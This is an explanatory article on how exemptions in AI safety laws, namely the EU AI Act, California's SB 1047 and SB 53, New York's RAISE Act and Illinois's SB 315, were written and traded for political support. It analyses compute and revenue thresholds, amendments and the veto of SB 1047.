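# Exemptions in AI safety laws: what they bought politically and what followed

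## What is an exemption in an AI safety law, and how can a trade be recognised?

AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These companies may have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks or report serious incidents to a public authority. No legislature has put such duties on everyone who works with AI. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each left out some developers, uses or events.

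An exemption is any rule that leaves a developer, a model, a use or an event outside a legal duty. This includes rules that aren't called exemptions, such as a definition or a starting date that leaves a firm out. A traded exemption is one that lawmakers grant to win support for a law or to end opposition to it.

### The laws

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, and a separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The first amendments, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Some of the Act's duties have not yet started, and the last begin in August 2028.

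California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. They would have had to adopt safety protocols, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Wiener came back with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish what they do about catastrophic risk and report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law sets no safety standard that models must meet.

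New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite was based on California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act is modelled on California's law and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two states requires.

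Congress may yet override the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

### Four ways to write an exemption

The simplest kind of exemption is an express exclusion, a clause that names who the law does not cover. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has two in a section headed "Exceptions". One exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The other exempts Empire AI, a consortium that supplies computing power to the state's researchers. The Act covers very few AI companies, but that limit comes from its definitions, several pages earlier, rather than from this section.

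Those definitions contain the second form, a size threshold, which can remove some of a firm's duties and leave others in place. New York copied its threshold from SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with such items as its release date, supported languages and intended uses.

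A narrow definition of the duty or the event is harder to spot, because the duty can still sound complete. SB 53 makes frontier developers report every "critical safety incident". One of the four kinds of incident is unauthorised access to, or theft of, a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but it counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt, the theft is not an incident of that kind and falls outside the reporting duty.

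The fourth form is delay, which exempts everyone temporarily. The AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules were due in August 2026 for sensitive uses like hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into already regulated products. The AI Omnibus moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The sixteen-month delay for sensitive uses is long in a field where the leading companies release new models every few months.

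Legislators can combine these forms of exemption. In Illinois, the heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both the computing threshold and the revenue threshold. Even for those developers, the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Compute thresholds

The figure of 10^26 operations is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies. An operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The figure is a total over the whole of training, not a rate. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mistakenly describes the threshold in SB 1047 as operations "per second".

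A simple rule gives the total for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

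Under the rule, training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the 10^26 threshold in the three American states. With 16 trillion tokens, the same model would take 0.96 × 10^26 FLOP and fall below the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP to have high-impact capabilities. That presumption brings the label "systemic risk" and extra duties. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just exceed the EU threshold.

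The rule agrees with the European Commission's own arithmetic. In one Commission example, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Six times the product of parameters and tokens is 7.52 × 10^22. This is a little below 10^23, the level above which the Commission treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose.

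The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they actually reached. The European Commission (2025) includes both methods in an annex to its guidelines. Another of its examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s and came to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so the figure implies that the chips ran at around half that speed.

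Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. The rule counts only that fraction, so a model advertised at a trillion parameters may fall far below the 10^26 threshold. But SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning by the developer along with the first training run, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

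Legislators like compute because a developer can work it out before training starts and outsiders can roughly check it, which no test of a model's abilities allows. But compute measures the input to training rather than the resulting abilities, which determine how dangerous a model is. Critics of SB 1047, whose case the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarises, argued that a threshold nobody could update might in time catch routine work and miss smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training. The Assembly committee accepted much the same point about SB 53, writing that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall as methods improve. A fixed threshold would then exempt a growing number of dangerous models each year without any vote to do so.

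### How a bill changes before it passes

In California, a bill goes through committees and a floor vote in one chamber, then through the same steps in the other. Committees can amend it, and sponsors often accept amendments to keep it moving. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to agree to the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and cannot strike out single clauses of an ordinary bill. A sponsor who fears a veto therefore has a strong reason to settle with the governor and the most vocal opponents before the last vote. SB 53's final amendments are dated 5 September 2025. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, and the Senate concurred the next day.

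New York's governor can also negotiate changes to a bill, called "chapter amendments", that are enacted after she signs it. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes, Hochul could agree the changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor, sign the bill as passed, and leave the legislature to enact them afterwards. Through this process, the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, had a quite different text by March 2026.

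In the EU, the Commission writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, each settle a position on it. Negotiators for all three then meet in private, in what is called a trilogue, and Parliament and the Council formally adopt the agreed text. The negotiators work from a table. For the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it has columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. Such a table is the best evidence of where an exemption came from. If a clause appears in the Council's column but not in the Commission's or Parliament's, the governments introduced it, though the table does not record what they conceded in return.

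### Telling a trade from an ordinary exemption

Four questions do most of the work.

1. Who asked for the exemption?
2. When did the text change?
3. What did the asker do next?
4. Would the law probably have passed without it?

A bargain is documented when a participant or an official record links the concession to the support. If the only evidence is the order of events, the bargain is an inference.

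Even good documents tend to show what was offered in a trade but not whether the other side accepted. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 is unusually explicit. It lists thirteen ways in which the bill had become narrower and introduces them with the words "To address opposition concerns". This establishes the motive and the approximate date, but not which opponent wanted which change or whether any of them gave something in return. Several business groups were still on record against the bill, though the committee cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Other evidence is needed to show that any opponent accepted the offer.

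Praise from an industry group after a law is signed is weak evidence that the group accepted a trade. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the RAISE Act was changed after the technology industry applied pressure and the sponsors sought stronger guardrails. On the day Hochul signed, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and welcomed the alignment with California. But a lobby will welcome a change it likes even if it promised nothing in return. It would be much stronger evidence if a group moved from opposition to neutrality on a known date, soon after the text changed, and gave the change as its reason.

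The fourth question is the hardest to answer because each bill passes or fails only once. The votes on SB 53 do little to settle it. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but that version dealt mainly with whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. The Assembly added the transparency and audit duties over the summer, then cut them back in September. The Senate agreed to the final text by 29 to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records. It never voted on the summer version that the concessions narrowed, so its two votes cannot show whether those concessions won anyone over. Newsom's decision mattered most in any case, and governors rarely publish the terms on which they would have refused to sign. The thirteen changes were also made together, so even if they saved the bill as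 a group, no one could tell which of them was needed.

Comparing states helps a little. California dropped independent audits from SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois enacted them in 2026. The Illinois law shows that an audit duty can get through a state legislature and past a governor, but not whether one could have done so in California a year earlier, when no other state had gone first. The answer to the fourth question will usually be "probably" at best.

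Before an exemption is called a trade, it is also necessary to rule out that it may simply fit duties to risk, or to what a firm is able to do. California's legislature gave that reason in SB 53, writing that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might then need further legislation. The EU's delay also has a practical defence. Firms were to show that they met the high-risk rules by following technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

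An exemption can have an innocent reason and still be part of a trade. A lobbyist who wants one will naturally cite the burden on small firms, and may be right about it. Readers can check whether the stated reason explains what the exemption covers. An earlier version of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, from before the September changes, describes a bill that required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer required audits, and the committee listed their removal first among the changes made to meet opposition. A shortage of auditors is a fair reason to wait until 2030, but it does not explain dropping the audits altogether.

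## What did California's SB 1047 concede, and why was it vetoed anyway?

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored Senator Wiener's bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Technology trade associations opposed it from the spring, and most of the large AI companies were against it by August. Wiener conceded a good deal to these critics, but in June the Assembly removed the largest exemption in the bill.

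### The exemption for models certified as safe

The 20 March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to do about as well as one on common tests, with no minimum cost. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training began. To do this, the developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a "hazardous capability", such as enabling a biological attack with mass casualties. The developer then certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

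By early June the bill called this a "limited duty exemption", and developers needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model was safe. The California Chamber of Commerce said nobody could use the exemption because of a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer would have to train a model to test it but could not start training until it knew whether the model qualified.

The Chamber had complained that the exemption was unusable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the timing made no sense and removed the exemption. It reasoned that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain scale are risky, so it was odd to exempt some of them entirely. The change made the bill stricter, because every developer of a covered model would now have to write a safety protocol and assess the risks.

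The committee closed some smaller gaps at the same time. The definition of "developer" had left out anyone who counted as a "computing cluster", so OpenAI might have avoided the bill's duties by buying its own cluster and training on that. The bill also exempted "derivative" models from most duties, even if the original developer owned them, so a developer could have copied its model onto different hardware and called the copy a derivative. A third clause excluded harms that people could have caused about as easily without the model. The committee pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have used a knife instead. It replaced the clause with a narrower exclusion for harms that come from publicly accessible information.

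### The $100 million floor

Wiener added the training-cost floor in the spring, and it was in the text of 5 June. A model was now covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing power. Salaries and data did not count towards the $100 million. The developer had to price the computing at average cloud rates, so a firm that owned its chips could not claim a lower figure.

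As computing gets cheaper, the floor exempts larger models. An Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed does about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $111 million, and the bill would apply. At $1.50 an hour, the same run costs $83 million, and the model would be exempt. The Assembly committee foresaw this effect and wrote that the legislature might one day have to lower the figure. It also estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, so the bill would at first have covered no existing model.

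Supporters constantly cited the floor to answer the charge that the bill would crush startups, but venture capital investors, Andreessen Horowitz prominent among them, were not persuaded. One of their complaints, that the threshold could shift, was only partly true. A state agency could revise the computing figure from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. The floor looks like a concession to startups and their investors, but that is an inference from whom it protected.

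### The shutdown duty

Open-source developers specifically feared the bill's requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. The early June text applied this to all copies on computers that the developer or a cluster operator controlled, but exempted copies released under certain standard licences. The Chamber of Commerce found the exemption hard to interpret and said the requirement would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

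The committee rewrote the bill's definition of a shutdown to exclude altered copies that the developer didn't control. The final text, in the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied the same limit to the original model. A developer would have had to be able to shut down only its own training runs and the copies it controlled.

This exemption is hard to object to on practical grounds, because developers cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. Requiring them to do so would in effect have banned open release. But the exemption means that the shutdown requirement does not cover any downloaded copy, including any that a criminal has altered.

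### The August amendments

The best-documented trade in SB 1047 involves Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In July 2024, Anthropic sent a "Support if Amended" letter proposing changes that would produce "a streamlined bill we could support". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists some of the requests. Anthropic wanted penalties only if a violation led to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, the references to perjury, and the requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power.

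On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that Wiener had proposed in response to several parties, including Anthropic. The newsletter's publisher is linked to one of the bill's sponsors, but Anthropic's account agrees with the newsletter's. Nathan Calvin set out the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he was senior policy counsel.

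Before the August amendments, the Attorney General could have sought a fine for any violation. Afterwards, a developer that broke its safety duties could be fined only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. A developer that spent $200 million on computing and then ignored its own safety protocol could have been fined up to $20 million for a first violation, but only if it resulted in one of those harms or threats. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply.

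Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked best, so the state should hold companies responsible for results and let them choose the methods. That argument is reasonable for a young field, but weaker for the harms this bill was about, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, because a fine comes too late to help and is small compared with the loss. In *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant found it "particularly concerning" that Anthropic wanted the bill to focus on "actual catastrophes". The final wording addressed some of this concern by allowing fines for an imminent threat and for ordinary injury or property damage.

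The amended bill required a developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that its model posed no such risk. Under the new standard, which is routine in negligence cases, a court would judge the developer's conduct rather than how the model turned out. The bill listed what the court should consider, including the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. This was the second change to the test since March, when a developer had to rule out the danger.

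Wiener removed the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave its main tasks, including updating the computing threshold and issuing safety guidance, to the existing Government Operations Agency. The agency would also have written binding rules for auditors, whereas the Division would only have offered them guidance. The bill would still have created a new oversight body, the Board of Frontier Models, which was originally meant to supervise the Division. Wiener's changes expanded the board from five members to nine, and the agency's rules would have needed its approval.

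To reassure people who build on open models, Wiener added a permanent $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. Calvin said that anyone who spends less than that on fine-tuning a covered model is not a "developer" and has no duties. He credited the amendments as a whole to talks with industry, academics and the open-source community, but did not say who had asked for this one.

A few changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. The final text also required audits from 2026, rather than from 2028 as in the June version.

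### Three companies and one open model

The fine-tuning exemption was wider than Calvin's summary suggests. Suppose a developer trains a model that exceeds both the 10^26-operation and $100 million limits, and releases the weights. Three companies download it and fine-tune it on H100s that rent for $2 an hour and run at half of peak speed. Each dollar buys about 9 × 10^17 operations.

| Company | Spending on fine-tuning | Operations | A "developer" under SB 1047? |
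|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 9 × 10^23 | No |
| B | $20 million | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |
| C | $40 million | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

Company A is exempt because it is under the $10 million threshold. Company B is over it but is also exempt, because the final text counted a fine-tuner as a developer only if it also used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At these prices, that much computing costs about $33 million. Company C meets both thresholds and has all the duties of a developer, including a safety protocol and yearly audits.

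At 2024 prices, then, the $10 million floor did very little, but it mattered more for the future. Starting in 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations but not the dollar figure, so small firms and academics would have kept their exemption whatever the agency decided. A company also would not have had to count fine-tuning that others had already done. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop groups from splitting up a large run to stay below the limit.

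The original developer was supposed to remain responsible for copies that others had altered only a little, which the bill called "covered model derivatives". But the August version seems to contain a drafting error, because it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That includes Company B's copy but not Company A's. The June version had no such condition, so someone probably inserted the new dollar figure in one place too many.

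Read literally, this would have left the cheapest alterations outside many of the original developer's duties, even though cheap alterations can matter a great deal. The Assembly committee noted OpenAI's statement that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked figures, which the committee thought might be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The developer would still have had to test how later changes might make its own model dangerous. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally, so a judge might well have corrected the error.

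### What the critics did next

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August, two days after the amended text appeared. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged that the bill was "substantially improved" and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was "not certain of this". He described the new version as about halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had proposed. The bill still required identity checks on cloud customers and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, a deadline Anthropic considered too short. The reporting duty was wider than the one SB 53 later imposed, because it covered theft of a model's weights even when nobody was hurt, if the theft clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

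This meets most of the tests for a traded exemption. Anthropic asked for named changes and offered its support in return. Wiener made about half of them, and within a week the company had changed its position and cited the changes as its reason. It gave only about half the support it had offered, since Amodei set out the bill's pros and cons for Newsom but did not ask him to sign it.

Elon Musk, who heads the AI developer xAI, said on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI remained critical. In late August, ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead of the states, so no exemption in a state bill could have met that objection.

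Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom for a veto: Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. They sent their letter on 15 August, before the Appropriations Committee passed the amendments. Only two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), signed a second letter four days later. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" and singled out the public reporting, but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support such a law, that Congress should act instead, and that the bill would push developers away from open models. When the CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, restated its opposition on 29 August, it cited the letter from all eight, although that letter was about the bill before it was amended.

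Other opponents also acknowledged the amendments but dismissed them. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) accepted that supporters had made changes "in good faith", but objected to the bill regulating model development at all. Narrowing the bill could not resolve this objection.

The floor votes don't show that the concessions won legislators over. The Senate passed the spring version by 32 votes to 1. On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. FastDemocracy's page on the bill also records 48 Assembly votes in favour. The number of senators against the bill rose from one to nine even though it had been weakened, probably because the campaign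 against it only got going over the summer. It might have lost more votes without the amendments. Overriding a veto requires two thirds of each house. The Senate's vote was above that mark, but the Assembly's was six short of the 54 required, and neither house attempted an override.

### Altered copies

The amendments did not resolve one objection from open-source developers. The final bill banned the release of a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or "materially enable" a catastrophe. A developer that published its weights could therefore be liable for what strangers did with altered copies. It could not pass that liability on to users through its licence, because the bill made such terms void. The Chamber of Commerce thought that liability should rest with the person who intended the harm. Lofgren and Eshoo predicted that companies would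 stop releasing their most capable models, and that criminals would download others from outside California.

Calvin replied that the bill followed ordinary negligence law. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model was no help, the developer had not "materially enabled" the harm and was not liable. This is correct as law, but it offers developers limited reassurance, because a covered model costs more than $100 million to train and very few criminals could build one from scratch. The defence would have been more useful to a developer whose model was no more dangerous than others already available.

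The care standard also protected developers, since a company that took reasonable care would not be liable merely because something terrible happened. The core disagreement was whether anyone can take reasonable care when releasing the weights of a very capable model, given that users can strip out its safeguards cheaply. If no one can, the bill would have kept some open models off the market. Supporters saw that as the purpose of the rule, at least for models that could help kill large numbers of people. Exempting altered copies would have left the most foreseeable route to misuse outside the law.

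### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

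Newsom's first complaint is that the bill covered too little, and his second is that it covered too much. These are consistent if he thought the law should regulate risky uses regardless of size. But supporters had offered the size limit as protection for startups. Removing it would have extended the bill to the companies whose investors were fighting it, and hardly any opponent had asked for that. Lofgren and Eshoo came closest when they warned that a handful of large regulated companies might capture their regulator and asked for ways for small firms to meet the same requirements.

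There is some reason to take Newsom at his word. The objection had technical merit, and the Assembly committee had accepted that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power might one day be capable of a catastrophe. The power to update the threshold would not have fully solved this, because the $100 million floor would still have exempted a cheap but dangerous model. Newsom had also just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI, which fits a preference for regulating uses. And he rejected the argument, made by OpenAI and eight members of his own party, that California should leave regulation to the federal government, which he could have used if he had only wanted an excuse.

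The evidence on the other side is stronger, though. Newsom called adaptability "critical" but did not mention that the bill provided for yearly updates to the computing threshold. His remark about basic functions was misleading, since the bill's duties concerned only catastrophic harm. He opened his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His demand for a law based on "empirical evidence and science" closely resembled the case Lofgren and Eshoo had made in August. Lofgren praised the veto in similar terms in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

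Above all, Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. That law uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test for its main duties, so it too concentrates on the largest developers. It omits SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty and ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Newsom may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that a crude size limit does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure. But if the size limit had been the decisive problem in 2024, it should have troubled him in 2025 too. More likely, he believed his criticism of the size limit but vetoed the bill because of what it required of the companies it covered. The August amendments had softened those requirements without removing them.

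## What did the size threshold in SB 53 buy, and whom does it leave out?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a panel of academics what a better law should contain. The panel, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its report in June 2025. The report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and outside assessment of models but, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted, did not seriously discuss legal liability. Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on these recommendations in early July. Over the next two months he added a revenue test and then raised its threshold fivefold.

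### From no revenue test to $500 million

The 8 July text of SB 53 had only a compute threshold. Every developer above 10^26 operations counted as a "large developer" and had to meet every duty in the bill. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that SB 53, unlike SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, had no dollar threshold.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wanted to avoid burdening startups. For its 16 July hearing, Wiener agreed to amend SB 53 so that a large developer must have more than $100 million in annual gross revenue as well as meet the compute threshold. Committee staff traced the figure to a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The same amendments deleted a finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers". If that finding was right, the revenue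 test added little protection for startups, since a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models is not small in any ordinary sense.

By 5 September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. In a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the increase among thirteen changes "to address opposition concerns". But the new text also gave some duties to developers below the threshold. A developer with $50 million in revenue, for example, lost part of the complete exemption it had gained in July.

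| Revenue of a developer above 10^26 operations | Text of 8 July | After the 16 July amendments | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | A few duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties, with audits from 2030 | A few duties |
| $5 billion | All duties | All duties, with audits from 2030 | All duties, no audits |

Another of the thirteen changes may benefit the biggest companies more. The July version of the bill required a large developer's safety protocol to cover all its foundation models or explain why it left some out. The September version required it to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer can now release models below that threshold, however capable, without publishing anything about them under SB 53.

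### The two tiers

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts about the model, a way to contact the developer and any general restrictions on use, but it doesn't have to discuss the model's dangers. The other duties that apply to all frontier developers matter more. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report such a risk.

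Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they do in response, how they protect the weights and how they use outside assessors. They must review the framework at least once a year. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models.

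The tiers differ in enforcement too. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the Assembly committee says this penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that skips its report or hides an incident therefore appears to face no fine under SB 53, although an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. The penalty is modest even for large developers, since a company that earns just over $500 million would pay at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue per violation.

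### Who changed position

The revenue test does not reduce the duties of a company that earns more than $500 million. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had the full duties whether the threshold was $100 million or $500 million, so their views of the final bill are weak evidence of what the test achieved.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic praised the exemption, saying smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens", but it wrote more about the shift from the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 to disclosure. Anthropic had suggested a revenue test itself, and Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the company gave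 technical assistance on the bill. It therefore looks more like a collaborator than an opponent whom Wiener won over.

Meta called the law "a positive step" only after Newsom had signed it. A month earlier, it had launched a political fund, Meta California, to resist AI regulation. Google took no public position. OpenAI wrote to Newsom on 11 August asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have relieved even the largest developers of duties.

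The trade associations went further and argued against the size test itself. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and TechNet said the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", because a small company can build a dangerous model. Their example was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had come close to the best American ones. They could also quote Newsom's working group, which had called thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". In July they had warned Wiener against adding a test based on money. In September they thanked him for other amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further.

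These groups may not have been sincere. Large companies would rather have their small rivals bear the same costs, and demanding that a bill regulate everyone is a good way to stall it. But Wiener's best-organised opponents had asked him to cover companies of every size, so exempting the smaller ones can't have been what won their support.

Nobody has said publicly who asked for the $500 million threshold. Mebust told the Public Press that the late amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about individual edits. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay by a critic of the bill, attributes the exemption to "coalition-building by Senator Wiener". That is a reasonable guess, but the essay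 doesn't name any coalition member who wanted the exemption.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047 a year earlier, while the Senate's final vote hardly changed. Some Assembly members clearly found the new bill easier to support, but they may not have needed the last round of amendments. In July, when the bill still had the $100 million figure and the audits, the Assembly committee had approved it by 10 to 0.

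The most likely political gain from the amendments was Newsom's signature. Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", and CPO Magazine reports that Wiener credited the bill's success to closer work with AI companies and the governor's office. Governors usually sign bills they have helped to shape, and Newsom signed this one on 29 September, saying that it protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a less enthusiastic remark from him, that the law "does a little, not enough". His office has not said which amendments it wanted, and the size threshold is only one possibility.

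### Liability and audits

Wiener made two other concessions that could explain the calmer reception: he dropped liability, and later he dropped audits.

The July version of SB 53, which predated the bill's revenue test, had already dropped SB 1047's liability provisions. It had neither the duty of reasonable care nor the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also lacked other provisions that ZwillGen lists as dropped, such as the duty to be able to shut a model down and penalties tied to the cost of computing.

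Opposition had already shrunk by then. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, while the committee's September analysis of SB 53 lists nine opponents, four of them opposed unless Wiener amended the bill. These figures come from different stages and may not be strictly comparable, but the drop is large. In July the committee named the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the coalition around the California Chamber of Commerce as the main opponents, and the same groups led the opposition in September. This suggests that the revenue test did not win over a large bloc.

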